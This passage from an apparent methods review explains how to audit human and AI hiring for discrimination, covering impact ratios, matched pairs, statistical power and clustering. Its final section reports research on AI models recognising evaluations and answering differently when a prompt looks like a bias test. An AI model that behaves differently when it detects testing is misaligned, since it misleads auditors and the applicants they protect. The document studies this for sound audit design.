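Results for one group also do not carry over to others. Neumark and Rich report that evidence on sex is much less consistent than evidence on race, and that employers' preferences often depend on whether people see the job as men's or women's work. In a large study of age that they cite, evidence of discrimination against older women remained after Neumark's correction, but the evidence for older men did not.

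## Disparities that matched pairs do not show

Suppose a warehouse uses software that rejects applicants who live more than ten miles away. An auditor submits pairs of applications with the same address, one under a Black name and one under a white name. The two applications in each pair always get the same answer, so the audit finds no gap. But if 60% of the real white applicants live within ten miles and 40% of the real Black applicants do, the software passes white applicants at one and a half times the rate of Black applicants.

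Matched pairs detect unequal treatment of similar people, but they miss the effect of a rule like this one because the auditor gives both applicants the same address. Erika Kirgios, a researcher at the University of Chicago, makes the same point about résumés in Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* (2024). Black and white Americans have had unequal access to education and other opportunities, so their real résumés differ on average. Finding the resulting disparities requires records of real applicants.

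### The impact ratio

The usual measure for such records is

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, from US guidelines issued in 1978, a ratio of pass rates below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Suppose 60 of 100 white applicants pass a test and 20 of 50 Black applicants do. The ratio is 40% / 60%, or 0.67, and the difference is 2.3 standard errors, above the 1.96 needed for significance, so the test shows a sign of adverse impact. With half as many applicants in each group and the same pass rates, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the difference would be only 1.6 standard errors, which is not statistically significant.

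A low ratio can start an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer can answer that the test measures something the job requires. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that this standard suits AI screening as well as it suited older tests. She is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law.

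A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out discrimination either. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, the ratio of contact rates for Black and white names was 0.92, even though the names caused the gap.

The guidelines may not last. According to OPM, the US government's personnel office, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unlawful because they encourage employers to consider race. National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to finish rescinding them in November, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. An agency cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act's own disparate impact provisions. But EEOC (2026) also proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the make-up of their workforces, which would leave less data for finding disparities.

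### Audits of real hiring records

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported passing ratios. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them, so those with poor results may have published nothing.

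Galdón-Clavell's audit covers about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial database and draw up shortlists for employers. Men and women did about equally well overall, but in jobs with middling salaries the impact ratio for women was 0.786. The records also contained no candidates aged 55 or over, an age group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An impact ratio cannot reveal this kind of exclusion because it counts only people who were considered. The data also did not include candidates' skills or experience, so the audit could not establish whether women fared worse than equally qualified men.

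*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The games measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The model then scored applicants from 0 to 1. The study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 58% of applicants got one, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

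The models used only data from the games, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built. An auditor who changed an applicant's name would have found no gap. The models still recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also report a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, averaged across positions, and both ratios pass the four-fifths rule.

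The guidelines apply to each job separately, however, and many positions failed. Bommasani and colleagues tested 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They found adverse impact in 136 positions (17.6%). With so many tests, some would show it by chance, and correcting for this statistically leaves 82 positions (10.6%). Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. After the same correction, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact on Asian applicants and 0.5% on white applicants.

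The comparison group at each position is whichever group did best there, partly by luck, and this makes the ratios look worse. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the result, because it would also have produced more failures for white applicants.

Pooling hides these disparities because a group's losses at one position can cancel out its gains at another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet selects equal shares of each sex overall. New York's rules let a vendor supply data from several employers, and the city's sample calculation appears to merge all of it. Software like pymetrics's could therefore pass a New York audit despite failing at many individual positions.

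The records do not show why the disparities arose. A model trained on a mostly white workforce may have learned to favour the way those employees played the games. Or the games may measure something that matters for the job and differs between groups. Bommasani and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no independent measure of applicants' ability. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that an aggregate ratio also cannot identify which rejections were unfair.

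Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make them undercount adverse impact, because positions with too few applicants of known race drop out of the analysis. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if applicants who state their race perform differently from those who don't.

### Rejection by every employer

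When many employers use one vendor, the same people may fail everywhere. If positions made independent decisions and recommended shares s₁, s₂, …, sₖ of their applicants, then

chance of rejection by all k positions = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₖ)

The average rejection rate in the pymetrics data was 41.8%. If decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, but the share rejected everywhere was higher than expected under independence for every number of applications. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate for this comparison, which is more accurate than the single average used here.

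One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at several employers. Also, 42 models served more than one employer.

Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on Kline and colleagues' 83,000 applications and found that rejections looked independent. Those employers ignored about 76% of applications, so if their decisions were independent, 6.4% of applicants would get no callback after ten applications. The observed figure was 3.2% (4 of 124 applicants), and the rates fitted independence well across all numbers of applications.

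This contrast is weaker evidence against shared software than it seems. Kline and colleagues did not send one person's résumé to many firms. Bommasani and colleagues counted résumés as the same applicant if they matched on first name and traits such as race, sex, age group and education, even if other details differed. Kline and colleagues had also designed all the résumés to be about equally attractive, so there were few consistently strong or weak applicants for employers to agree on. Employers that shared no software would still often reject the same real applicants, such as those with little experience. A better comparison would follow the same real people as they apply to employers with different vendors.

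Software allows a test that would be impossible with human employers. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of past applicants through 495 of its models, which produced usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the researchers limited each person to models that had screened applicants with overlapping job choices, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

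### Testing fairness corrections with audit résumés

Companies often train screening software on their own past decisions, which may be biased. A common remedy is to adjust the training data until each group has the same success rate. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy on data from an earlier correspondence study of age discrimination. In that study, researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

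Sariola and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict the callbacks, as a company might when automating its hiring. They then deleted unsuccessful older applicants from the training data at random until both age groups had the same callback rate, and trained the models again. To measure fairness, they took the applicants whom employers had not called back, calculated the share in each age group that the model would have selected, and subtracted the older group's share from the younger group's. A positive result means the model favours younger applicants.

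The correction changed the gap for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, from 0.038 to −0.031. The negative gap suggests a slight preference for older applicants. But this test treats the employers' decisions as correct. If an employer rejected a good applicant for being too old, the test counts the same rejection by software as correct.

A made-up example from the paper shows how much this can matter. Suppose employers rejected 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and the software would have selected 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 0.10. Suppose also that another 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and that 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved callbacks. The software would have selected 15 from each of these groups of 20. With the employers' mistakes corrected, the software would have wrongly selected 45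 of 120 younger applicants and 5 of 80 older ones, a gap of 0.31.

With ordinary company records, nobody knows how many decisions to correct, because one age group may be better qualified. In the correspondence study, the résumés were comparable by design, so without discrimination the callback rates should have been about equal. Sariola and colleagues used a model to estimate how much age had affected each decision, then changed outcomes until the rates matched. Measured against these repaired outcomes, the supposedly fair random forest favoured younger applicants by 0.042 and a neural network by 0.095. When the random forest was also trained on repaired data, its gap fell to 0.017, with a small loss of accuracy.

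The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on which outcomes the researchers changed, and the true outcomes are unknown. As printed, their procedure also changes the outcomes of the older applicants who would have benefited least from being younger, although the text says it targets people for whom age was decisive. This may be a misprint. If the résumés are comparable, a simpler check would be to compare how often the software selects each age group, which doesn't require correcting any outcomes.

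### Direct and systemic discrimination

Comparing identical résumés can also miss discrimination that happened earlier. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) propose a way to measure it. They define direct discrimination as different treatment of people who present the same information. Systemic discrimination arises when direct discrimination in other decisions, such as an earlier hiring round, changes the information people can present. Total discrimination is the sum of the two.

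To measure all three, they use an "iterated audit", which follows the effects of one decision into the next. An October 2024 version of the paper describes an experiment that sent about 1,000 applications to car companies. Among applicants with no experience, 25.6% of those with white names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the rates were 31% and 27%. An audit limited to experienced applicants would show a gap of only 4 percentage points and would leave out the Black applicants who never got a first job.

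Suppose 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants get that first job. At the callback rates above, 29.9% of all white applicants and 18.7% of all Black applicants would get a callback in the next round, a total gap of 11.2 points. If Black applicants had as much experience as white ones, their rate would rise to 24.2%. The systemic part of the gap is therefore 5.5 points, and the remaining 5.7 are direct.

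That split depends on which group is used to measure the value of experience. The calculation uses the 13.8 points that experience adds for Black applicants. If it used the 5.4 points that experience adds for white applicants, the systemic part would be only 2.2 points. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the calculation can matter and suggest averaging the two results.

They estimate that systemic discrimination made up about half the total in places with a typical number of job openings. This figure relies on an estimate of how many callbacks turn into jobs, which came from a survey of 107 hiring managers. The evidence that experience narrows the racial gap is also fairly weak, significant only at the 10% level.

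Their second experiment used a language model to write recommendation letters from identical résumés under male and female names. As in earlier research, the letters described men and women differently. The researchers then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates from three groups: men with letters written for men, women with letters written for men (with the name and pronouns changed), and women with letters written for women.

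When women had letters written for men, managers rated them about as highly as men, so there was no clear direct discrimination. Managers rated women with letters written for women 0.27 standard deviations lower on likelihood of hiring than women with letters written for men, and expected to pay them less. A standard correspondence study, which gives both sexes the same letter, would have missed this difference. The candidates were fictitious, so the effect on real hiring could be smaller.

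Researchers also have to decide which earlier decisions to include. The letter experiment holds the résumé fixed, so it leaves out any discrimination that affected a woman's education or previous jobs.

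## Sample size and statistical power

Many of the gaps in these audits are about 2 percentage points or less. A small study will usually miss a gap of that size, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the target treats everyone alike. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a true gap of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, using a test with a 5% chance of finding a gap when there is none.

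### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

When both applications in a matched pair get the same answer, the pair doesn't show which applicant the target prefers. A test for a gap therefore uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two answers differ, as Fay (2020) explains in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*.

Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white applicant succeeds, and c the number in which only the Black applicant does. If the name makes no difference, each discordant pair is like a coin toss, so b and c should be about equal. Chance will still push them apart, and the standard deviation of b − c is then √(b + c). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the difference with that amount of chance variation:

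z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5-turbo's split of 953 to 443, z is nearly 14.

In-person audits provide much less data. In the three cities that Heckman reviewed, testers carried out 583 audits, but only 107 were discordant. Washington's split of 46 to 14 gives a z of 4.1, which is strong evidence of a preference for white testers. Chicago's split of 19 to 9 gives 1.9, just short of significance. With so few pairs, an exact coin-toss calculation is safer, and it shows that chance would produce a split at least as uneven as Chicago's about 9% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats every audit as independent when the same few testers carried out many of them.

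### How many pairs a study needs

Pairs with the same answer still affect the size of the gap, which is (b − c) divided by the number of all pairs. Call the gap δ and the share of discordant pairs d. The number of pairs a study needs is

n = [z(α/2)·√d + z(β)·√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

where z(α/2) is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and z(β) is 0.84 for 80% power. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, credits this formula to R. J. Connor (1987).

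Suppose employers call back 25% of white applicants and 23% of Black applicants, so δ is 0.02. Suppose also that employers call back only the white applicant in 6% of pairs and only the Black applicant in 4%, so 10% of pairs are discordant. The formula gives about 1,960 pairs, or 3,920 applications. If each employer instead received a single application, the study would need about 7,150 applications per group, or 14,300 in all.

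Pairing helps because some employers call back almost everyone and others almost no one. In an unpaired study, one group may get more of the generous employers by chance. Both applicants in a pair face the same employer, so that source of error cancels out. How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between an employer's two answers. If p₁ and p₂ are the two callback rates,

d = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

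The table applies both formulas to callback rates of 25% and 23%.

| Discordant pairs | Correlation between the two answers | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 980 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 3,920 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 5,880 |
| 36.5% | 0 | 7,160 |

In the last row, the two answers are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the required sample size. The size of the gap affects the required sample size even more than the discordant share does. With 10% of pairs discordant, detecting a gap of 1 point instead of 2 raises the number of pairs needed from 1,960 to about 7,850.

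Researchers seldom know the discordant share before they start, a difficulty that Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) point out in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*. It was between 13% and 25% in Heckman's three cities. Among the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, it ranged from 2% to 15%, so studies with the same number of pairs had very different power. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in 2.3% of its 24,024 pairs and GPT-oss-120b in 11.7%. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that a study has an 80% chance of finding, was therefore about 0.27 percentage points for Gemma and 0.62 for GPT-oss. A gap of half a point would almost certainly have been detected in Gemma but could easily have been missed in GPT-oss.

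Researchers can estimate the discordant share from a pilot or an earlier study. AEA RCT Registry (2022) lists a study of Czech unemployment offices whose power calculation starts from the shares of officials expected to answer both a Czech and a Roma sender, only one of them, or neither. Without such estimates, the cautious choice is to assume the two answers are unrelated. Even that assumption can be too optimistic if the two applicants compete for one interview, since a callback for one then makes a callback for the other less likely.

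Sometimes researchers can't send both versions to one target, because two similar emails might look suspicious. They can instead pair similar targets, such as two legislators from the same party and state, and randomly choose which one gets which name. *Inference in Experiments With Matched Pairs* (Bai, Romano and Shaikh, 2021) shows that the usual tests can overstate the uncertainty in this design, and so detect gaps less often than they should. An ordinary t-test does this because it ignores the pairing. The standard t-test for matched pairs does it when the effect varies with the traits used for matching, for example if legislators of one party discriminate more. Bai and colleagues provide a corrected standard error that restores the lost power.

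Researchers can also reduce the number of applications they need by varying several signals at once. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) works out the sample sizes for such designs. If researchers randomise race and sex independently, every application helps to measure both effects, so measuring the second effect requires no extra applications. Testing whether the racial gap differs between men and women requires a larger sample, because researchers have to subtract one gap from another, each measured on half the sample, which doubles the standard error. A study that needs 14,300 unpaired applications to find a racial gap of 2 points would need about 57,000 to find a 2-point difference between the men's gap and the women's.

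### Evidence against one employer

A regulator has to decide which employers to investigate, and an average over thousands of employers does not help much. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) studied how many applications it would take to identify individual employers that discriminate. They used data from an experiment by Nunley and colleagues (2015), who sent four applications to each of 2,305 jobs for recent graduates. Employers called back 18.0% of applicants with white names and 15.4% of those with Black names.

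Kline and Walters fitted a model in which employers differ in how readily they call people back, and some also discriminate against Black applicants. In the version that fitted best, employers discriminated at only about 17% of jobs, but at those jobs the odds of a callback were more than 50 times higher for white applicants. The small average gap therefore came from a minority of employers who rarely called Black applicants.

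With the model, a regulator can use Bayes' rule to combine one employer's record with what is known about employers in general:

probability that the job discriminates = (share of jobs that discriminate × chance of this record at such a job) / chance of this record at any job

If an employer calls back two white applicants and neither of two Black ones, the model gives a 62% chance that the employer discriminates in filling that job. Another method in the paper, which makes fewer assumptions, puts the chance at 85% or more. Both results come from the same data, so a regulator should be wary of treating either as the true probability for a particular employer.

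Suppose the regulator investigates only when the model gives at least an 80% probability of discrimination. With four applications per job, hardly any employer reaches that threshold. With ten, five from Black applicants and five from white applicants, the regulator catches about 7.5% of the employers who discriminate and wrongly investigates fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, 170 have an employer who discriminates, and the regulator catches about 13 of them while wrongly investigating one or two other employers. If the five Black applicants have better résumés than the five white ones, the share caught rises to about 10%, because rejecting stronger applicants is stronger evidence of discrimination. The regulator would need an earlier experiment to know how much a better résumé normally helps.

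An accusation based on such a test would usually be right, but the test would miss more than 90% of the jobs where employers discriminate, since callbacks are rare and an employer who ignores all ten applicants gives almost no evidence either way.

An ordinary significance test would work less well. If a regulator tested each employer at the 1% level, it would investigate 1% of the employers that don't discriminate, or about 8 per 1,000 jobs. With only four applications per job, it would also investigate some employers that have just a 33% chance of discriminating.

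These estimates assume that an employer treats each application independently of the others. Kline and Walters found no sign that this assumption failed in a Mexican experiment that sent eight applications per job, but they suspect it would fail with many more. They also assumed that the regulator knows how discrimination varies across employers. When they dropped the two-group model and used only what the data could establish about that variation, a cautious regulator investigated only slightly fewer jobs.

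An auditor who tests an employer's AI system through its application portal faces the same limit on the number of applications. With direct access to the model, the auditor can send thousands of pairs, but it is then easy to overestimate how much evidence those pairs provide.

### Thousands of requests, few independent observations

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests, but only to five models and with only 12 base profiles for each kind of decision. A model might favour Black applicants on one profile and white applicants on another because of details in each résumé. Sending the same profile a thousand more times gives a better estimate of the gap for that profile but no information about any other.

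Suppose researchers use K profiles and measure the gap R times on each. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gap between profiles, and e the standard deviation of the random error in one measurement. The standard error of the average gap is

SE = √[s²/K + e²/(KR)]

More repeats reduce only the second term, which is already small for a model at temperature zero. The table uses s = 0.10 points on a five-point scale and e = 0.05. The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors, because 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

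| Profiles | Measurements of each | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.081 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.064 |

Twenty times as many requests lower the minimum detectable effect by a tenth. Twice as many profiles lower it by almost 30%.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models evaluate each of 210 résumés 20 times at a temperature of zero, for 16,800 evaluations. For each of 14 jobs, the résumés were 15 versions of one original, with qualifications added or removed. The repeats show how consistently a model scores the same résumé, but any claim about how it would treat other people's résumés depends on the 14 originals.

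When each name in a study signals one race, a racial gap is a difference between two lists of names, and one unusual name on a short list can create or hide a gap. Researchers deal with this by clustering, which means treating all the answers for one name as a linked group when calculating the uncertainty.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, shows how much this can change a result. Models played a venture capitalist and decided how much to invest in a start-up, while the founder's name and university varied. The study used 36 names and 5,400 requests per run of a model. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 invested 0.47 standard deviations more in founders from elite universities. A year later, under the same model name and with an identical prompt, the premium was 0.37. Treating each request as independent, and correcting for the nine effects under test, Facchini got a p-value of 0.029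 for the change. Clustering by name raised it to 0.585. With clustering, the smallest change that the study could reliably detect also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18, before any correction for multiple tests.

Neither p-value is quite right for the university premium. Every name appeared with every university, so an odd name should affect both groups of founders alike, and clustering by name is stricter than it needs to be. But the premium also depends on only three elite universities and three others, which clustering by name doesn't account for. For the founders' origins, where each group had just six names, clustering is essential. The preference for French names over white American ones disappeared during the year, a change that was highly significant when Facchini counted requests (p below 0.001) but not after clustering and correction (p = 0.131). A joint test of all nine effects was still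 significant with clustering, so the model's behaviour had probably changed, though the study can't establish which effect changed.

In other audits, clustering makes little difference. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings, and their confidence intervals barely changed when they clustered by posting. They did not cluster by name, although the same names recur across thousands of pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran left out each name and each profile in turn, and none of their main results moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

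Whether to count models in the same way depends on the question. An employer who wants to know about one model doesn't need a sample of models. A claim about language models in general would need many more than five, so Vohra and Ravikiran limit their averages to the five they tested. Profiles must always be counted this way, because the 12 fictitious applicants matter only as a sample of a larger group.

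A whole run can also be unrepresentative. Facchini tested Claude Fable 5.1 twice, five weeks apart, with the same settings. The model's premium for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, and this change remained significant after clustering and correction. All 5,400 requests in a run sample the service within a few hours, so researchers who want to know how a model usually behaves should spread their requests over several days or weeks.

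### Testing many gaps at once

Audits of models often test many groups, models and formats, because adding a test is easy. If 14 models all treated names equally, and an independent test of each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. With 36 such tests, it would be 84%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 14 models the threshold is 0.36%. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast had p-values of 4.1% and 1.9% in Gao and colleagues' audit, so their apparent preferences for Black names were not statistically significant after the correction. Facchini and Roy and colleagues used the Holm correction, which applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser threshold to each one after that. It gives the same protection against false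 alarms and finds at least as many real effects. Vohra and Ravikiran used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings rather than trying to prevent every one.

All of these corrections reduce power. In the earlier example, a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests would raise the required sample from 1,960 pairs to about 4,070. The result can also depend on which tests researchers include in the correction. When Google replaced one model with another, the premium for elite universities shrank. Facchini's adjusted p-value for this change was 0.040 after correction for the nine tests on that pair of models, and 0.160 after correction for the 36 tests on all four pairs. Researchers should therefore decide on the set of tests before they see the data, and preferably choose one main test that needs no correction.

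### Making a null result informative

The minimum detectable effect is the first thing to check when an audit finds no gap. In Vohra and Ravikiran's first set of hiring rankings, it was 0.251 places, almost four times the largest gap Lukk had reported, so the null result was very weak evidence that no gap existed.

The figure describes how the study would perform on average, before anyone knows the result, but it is easy to misread as an upper limit on the true gap. Researchers have to look at the confidence interval to find out which gaps the data exclude.

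They can also check the method by planting a disparity of known size and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their medical triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis would have detected a large disparity. But the intervals for the two smallest disparities, which are closest to the gaps in dispute, include zero, so the study could not have distinguished them from no disparity.

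A planted disparity of this kind tests the statistics and the code, but not whether the model detected the names or whether its answer format can reveal a preference. To test those, researchers can change something in the application that should affect the result. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé. When the model Nemotron-3-Ultra gave numerical scores, its average score fell for all 14 jobs. When it gave yes-or-no decisions, it shortlisted the weaker résumé less often for only two of the 14. If removing qualifications hardly changes the yes-or-no answers, finding no change when only the name differs is weak evidence of fairness. In a separate test of 400 first names, Nemotron's scores differed significantly in 29 comparisons between groups, while the other three models showed no significant differences. Roy and colleagues warn that even those three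 may not be neutral.

The most direct way to support a claim of no meaningful gap is an equivalence test. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest gap they would consider important. They then look for evidence against the assumption that the true gap is at least that large in either direction, whereas in an ordinary test they would look for evidence against the assumption that the gap is zero. To do this, they calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

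Vohra and Ravikiran used this test to rule out a hiring penalty as large as Lukk's. The margin was 0.067 places. Their first rankings failed because the interval reached 0.174, but the enlarged sample passed. A gap can pass the test and still differ from zero. Before correction for multiple tests, the 95% interval for Black applicants' advantage in the hiring ratings was 0.002 to 0.092 points, which excludes zero. The 90% interval stopped at 0.084, inside the margin of 0.090.

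Equivalence tests can need large samples. If 10% of pairs are discordant and there is no true gap, researchers need about 2,140 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 2 percentage points, and about 8,570 to rule out a gap of 1 point. This can tempt researchers to choose a wide margin, or to choose one after seeing the data. Facchini did not set margins in advance, and could show that the change in GPT-4.1's university premium was smaller than 0.20 standard deviations but not that it was smaller than 0.10.

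The choice of margin is also a judgement about harm. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from Lukk's published results, which makes sense for testing whether those results also apply to hiring. An employer that interviews only its highest-scoring applicants might need a much narrower margin, because at a high cut-off even a small gap in scores can greatly reduce the number of interviews a group gets.

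## When the target recognises the test

All these calculations assume that targets treat test applications as they would real ones. If some targets know or suspect that someone is testing them, a larger sample only measures more precisely how they behave when watched.

### How recognition changes the gap

Suppose a share q of targets recognise the test. Let δ be the gap that targets show when they suspect nothing, and w the gap shown by those who have noticed. Then

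observed gap = (1 − q) × δ + q × w

If the true gap is 5 percentage points, 40% of targets notice the test, and those who notice treat everyone equally, the study finds a gap of 0.6 × 5, or 3 points. When each target gets one message, the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap, so researchers need (5/3)², or about 2.8 times, as many messages to detect it. The larger sample doesn't remove the bias, so the estimate will still be close to 3 points. Targets who notice may also overcompensate. If they favour the disadvantaged group by 7.5 points, the observed gap is zero.

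The formula assumes that targets who notice the test would otherwise have discriminated as much as the rest, which may be wrong. A large employer with its own lawyers could be both quicker to spot a test and less biased, in which case recognition would hide less discrimination than the formula implies.

Recognition can also create a gap in response rates if one group's messages arouse more suspicion. Suppose officials answer 60% of the emails they believe are real, regardless of the sender's race, and ignore any they suspect are fake. If they suspect 10% of the emails with white names and 20% of those with Black names, they answer 54% and 48%, a gap of 6 points. If they instead answer every suspicious email to be safe, the rates are 64% and 68%, and Black senders seem to have an advantage.

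Whether the 6-point gap is a mistake depends on why officials are suspicious. An official who mistakes real constituents with unfamiliar names for impostors will ignore them too, so the gap reflects how real people are treated. But if officials are suspicious only because researchers sent several odd emails in one month, real constituents don't face that problem.

### Four emails to each loan officer

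The clearest evidence on people comes from *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies* (Balfe, Button and colleagues, 2021; later published in *Field Methods*). In late 2018 the researchers emailed 118 American mortgage loan officers to ask for help with getting a loan. Each officer got one email from a male couple, one from a female couple and two from different-sex couples, sent a week apart in random order. The senders showed which kind of couple they were by mentioning a husband or wife. The researchers counted any reply within two weeks that a person seemed to have written.

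| Email | Replies to different-sex couples | Replies to same-sex couples | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70.8% | 42.9% | 27.9 |
| Second | 73.7% | 50.8% | 22.9 |
| Third | 72.1% | 60.4% | 11.7 |
| Fourth | 26.2% | 42.9% | −16.7 |

Using all the emails and adjusting for their other details, Balfe and colleagues estimated a gap of 11.4 points. The estimate rose to 15.6 points when they dropped each officer's second email from a same-sex couple and all later emails to that officer, and to 27.2 when they also dropped the remaining third emails. The first emails alone gave a similar but less precise figure. If the true gap is 27.2 points and officers who recognised the test treated everyone equally, the formula implies that recognition affected about 58% of the full sample.

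In the fourth week, the officers with the most reason to be suspicious were those emailed by different-sex couples. They had already heard from both same-sex couples, while officers whose fourth email came from a same-sex couple had previously heard from only one. The reversal that week therefore does not mean that officers had come to prefer same-sex couples.

This is strong evidence that something went wrong as the emails accumulated, but weaker evidence that officers recognised a study, because nobody asked them whether they had. A spam filter that had learned to detect the researchers' templates could also have cut replies in the last week. The sample is also small, so the first-week gap of 28 points has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, and the researchers designed the experiment as a pilot, not as a study of detection. They cite one similar result, from Weichselbaumer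 (2015), who found less discrimination against lesbians when employers received applications from both a lesbian and a straight woman than when they received only one.

A language model that keeps no memory between requests can recognise a test only from what is in the current request, so testing it for several weeks doesn't make it more likely to recognise a test.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

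Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic attempt to find out whether AI models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of both kinds, from 61 sources, and asked which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI agent carried out a task with tools. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

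Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three large American companies did better than its predecessors. Part of this ability may have little to do with recognising tests. In a side experiment that used only real conversations, every model judged those with Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those with other models. Which model had written the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

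Résumé screening is a difficult case because real use can look like a test. An employer's software sends résumés automatically, in a fixed format, without a person taking part in the conversation. Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham and colleagues' questions because it assumed that real requests always come from a human user, so it would misclassify automated work such as sorting email.

An audit is less misleading if the model also mistakes some real screening requests for tests. Suppose again that the gap is 5 points when the model treats a request as real and zero when it treats it as a test. If the model treats 40% of audit requests and 10% of real ones as tests, the audit measures a gap of 3 points, while real applicants face a gap of 4.5. If it treats 40% of both as tests, real applicants also face a gap of 3 points, and the audit is accurate.

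### Prompts that look like bias tests

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) studied how models' answers change when a prompt looks more like a bias test. Gao and Kreiss gave six open models prompts about people with physical traits such as long hair or a moustache, then measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". Some prompts asked for the first word that came to mind and others for the first "gendered pronoun". Gao and Kreiss also varied whether the prompt gave an instruction or was a sentence to continue.

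These edits changed most models' pronouns by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change). Mentioning gender usually changed them more than adding an instruction did. Prompts that looked more like bias tests made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the results shifted and sometimes reversed.

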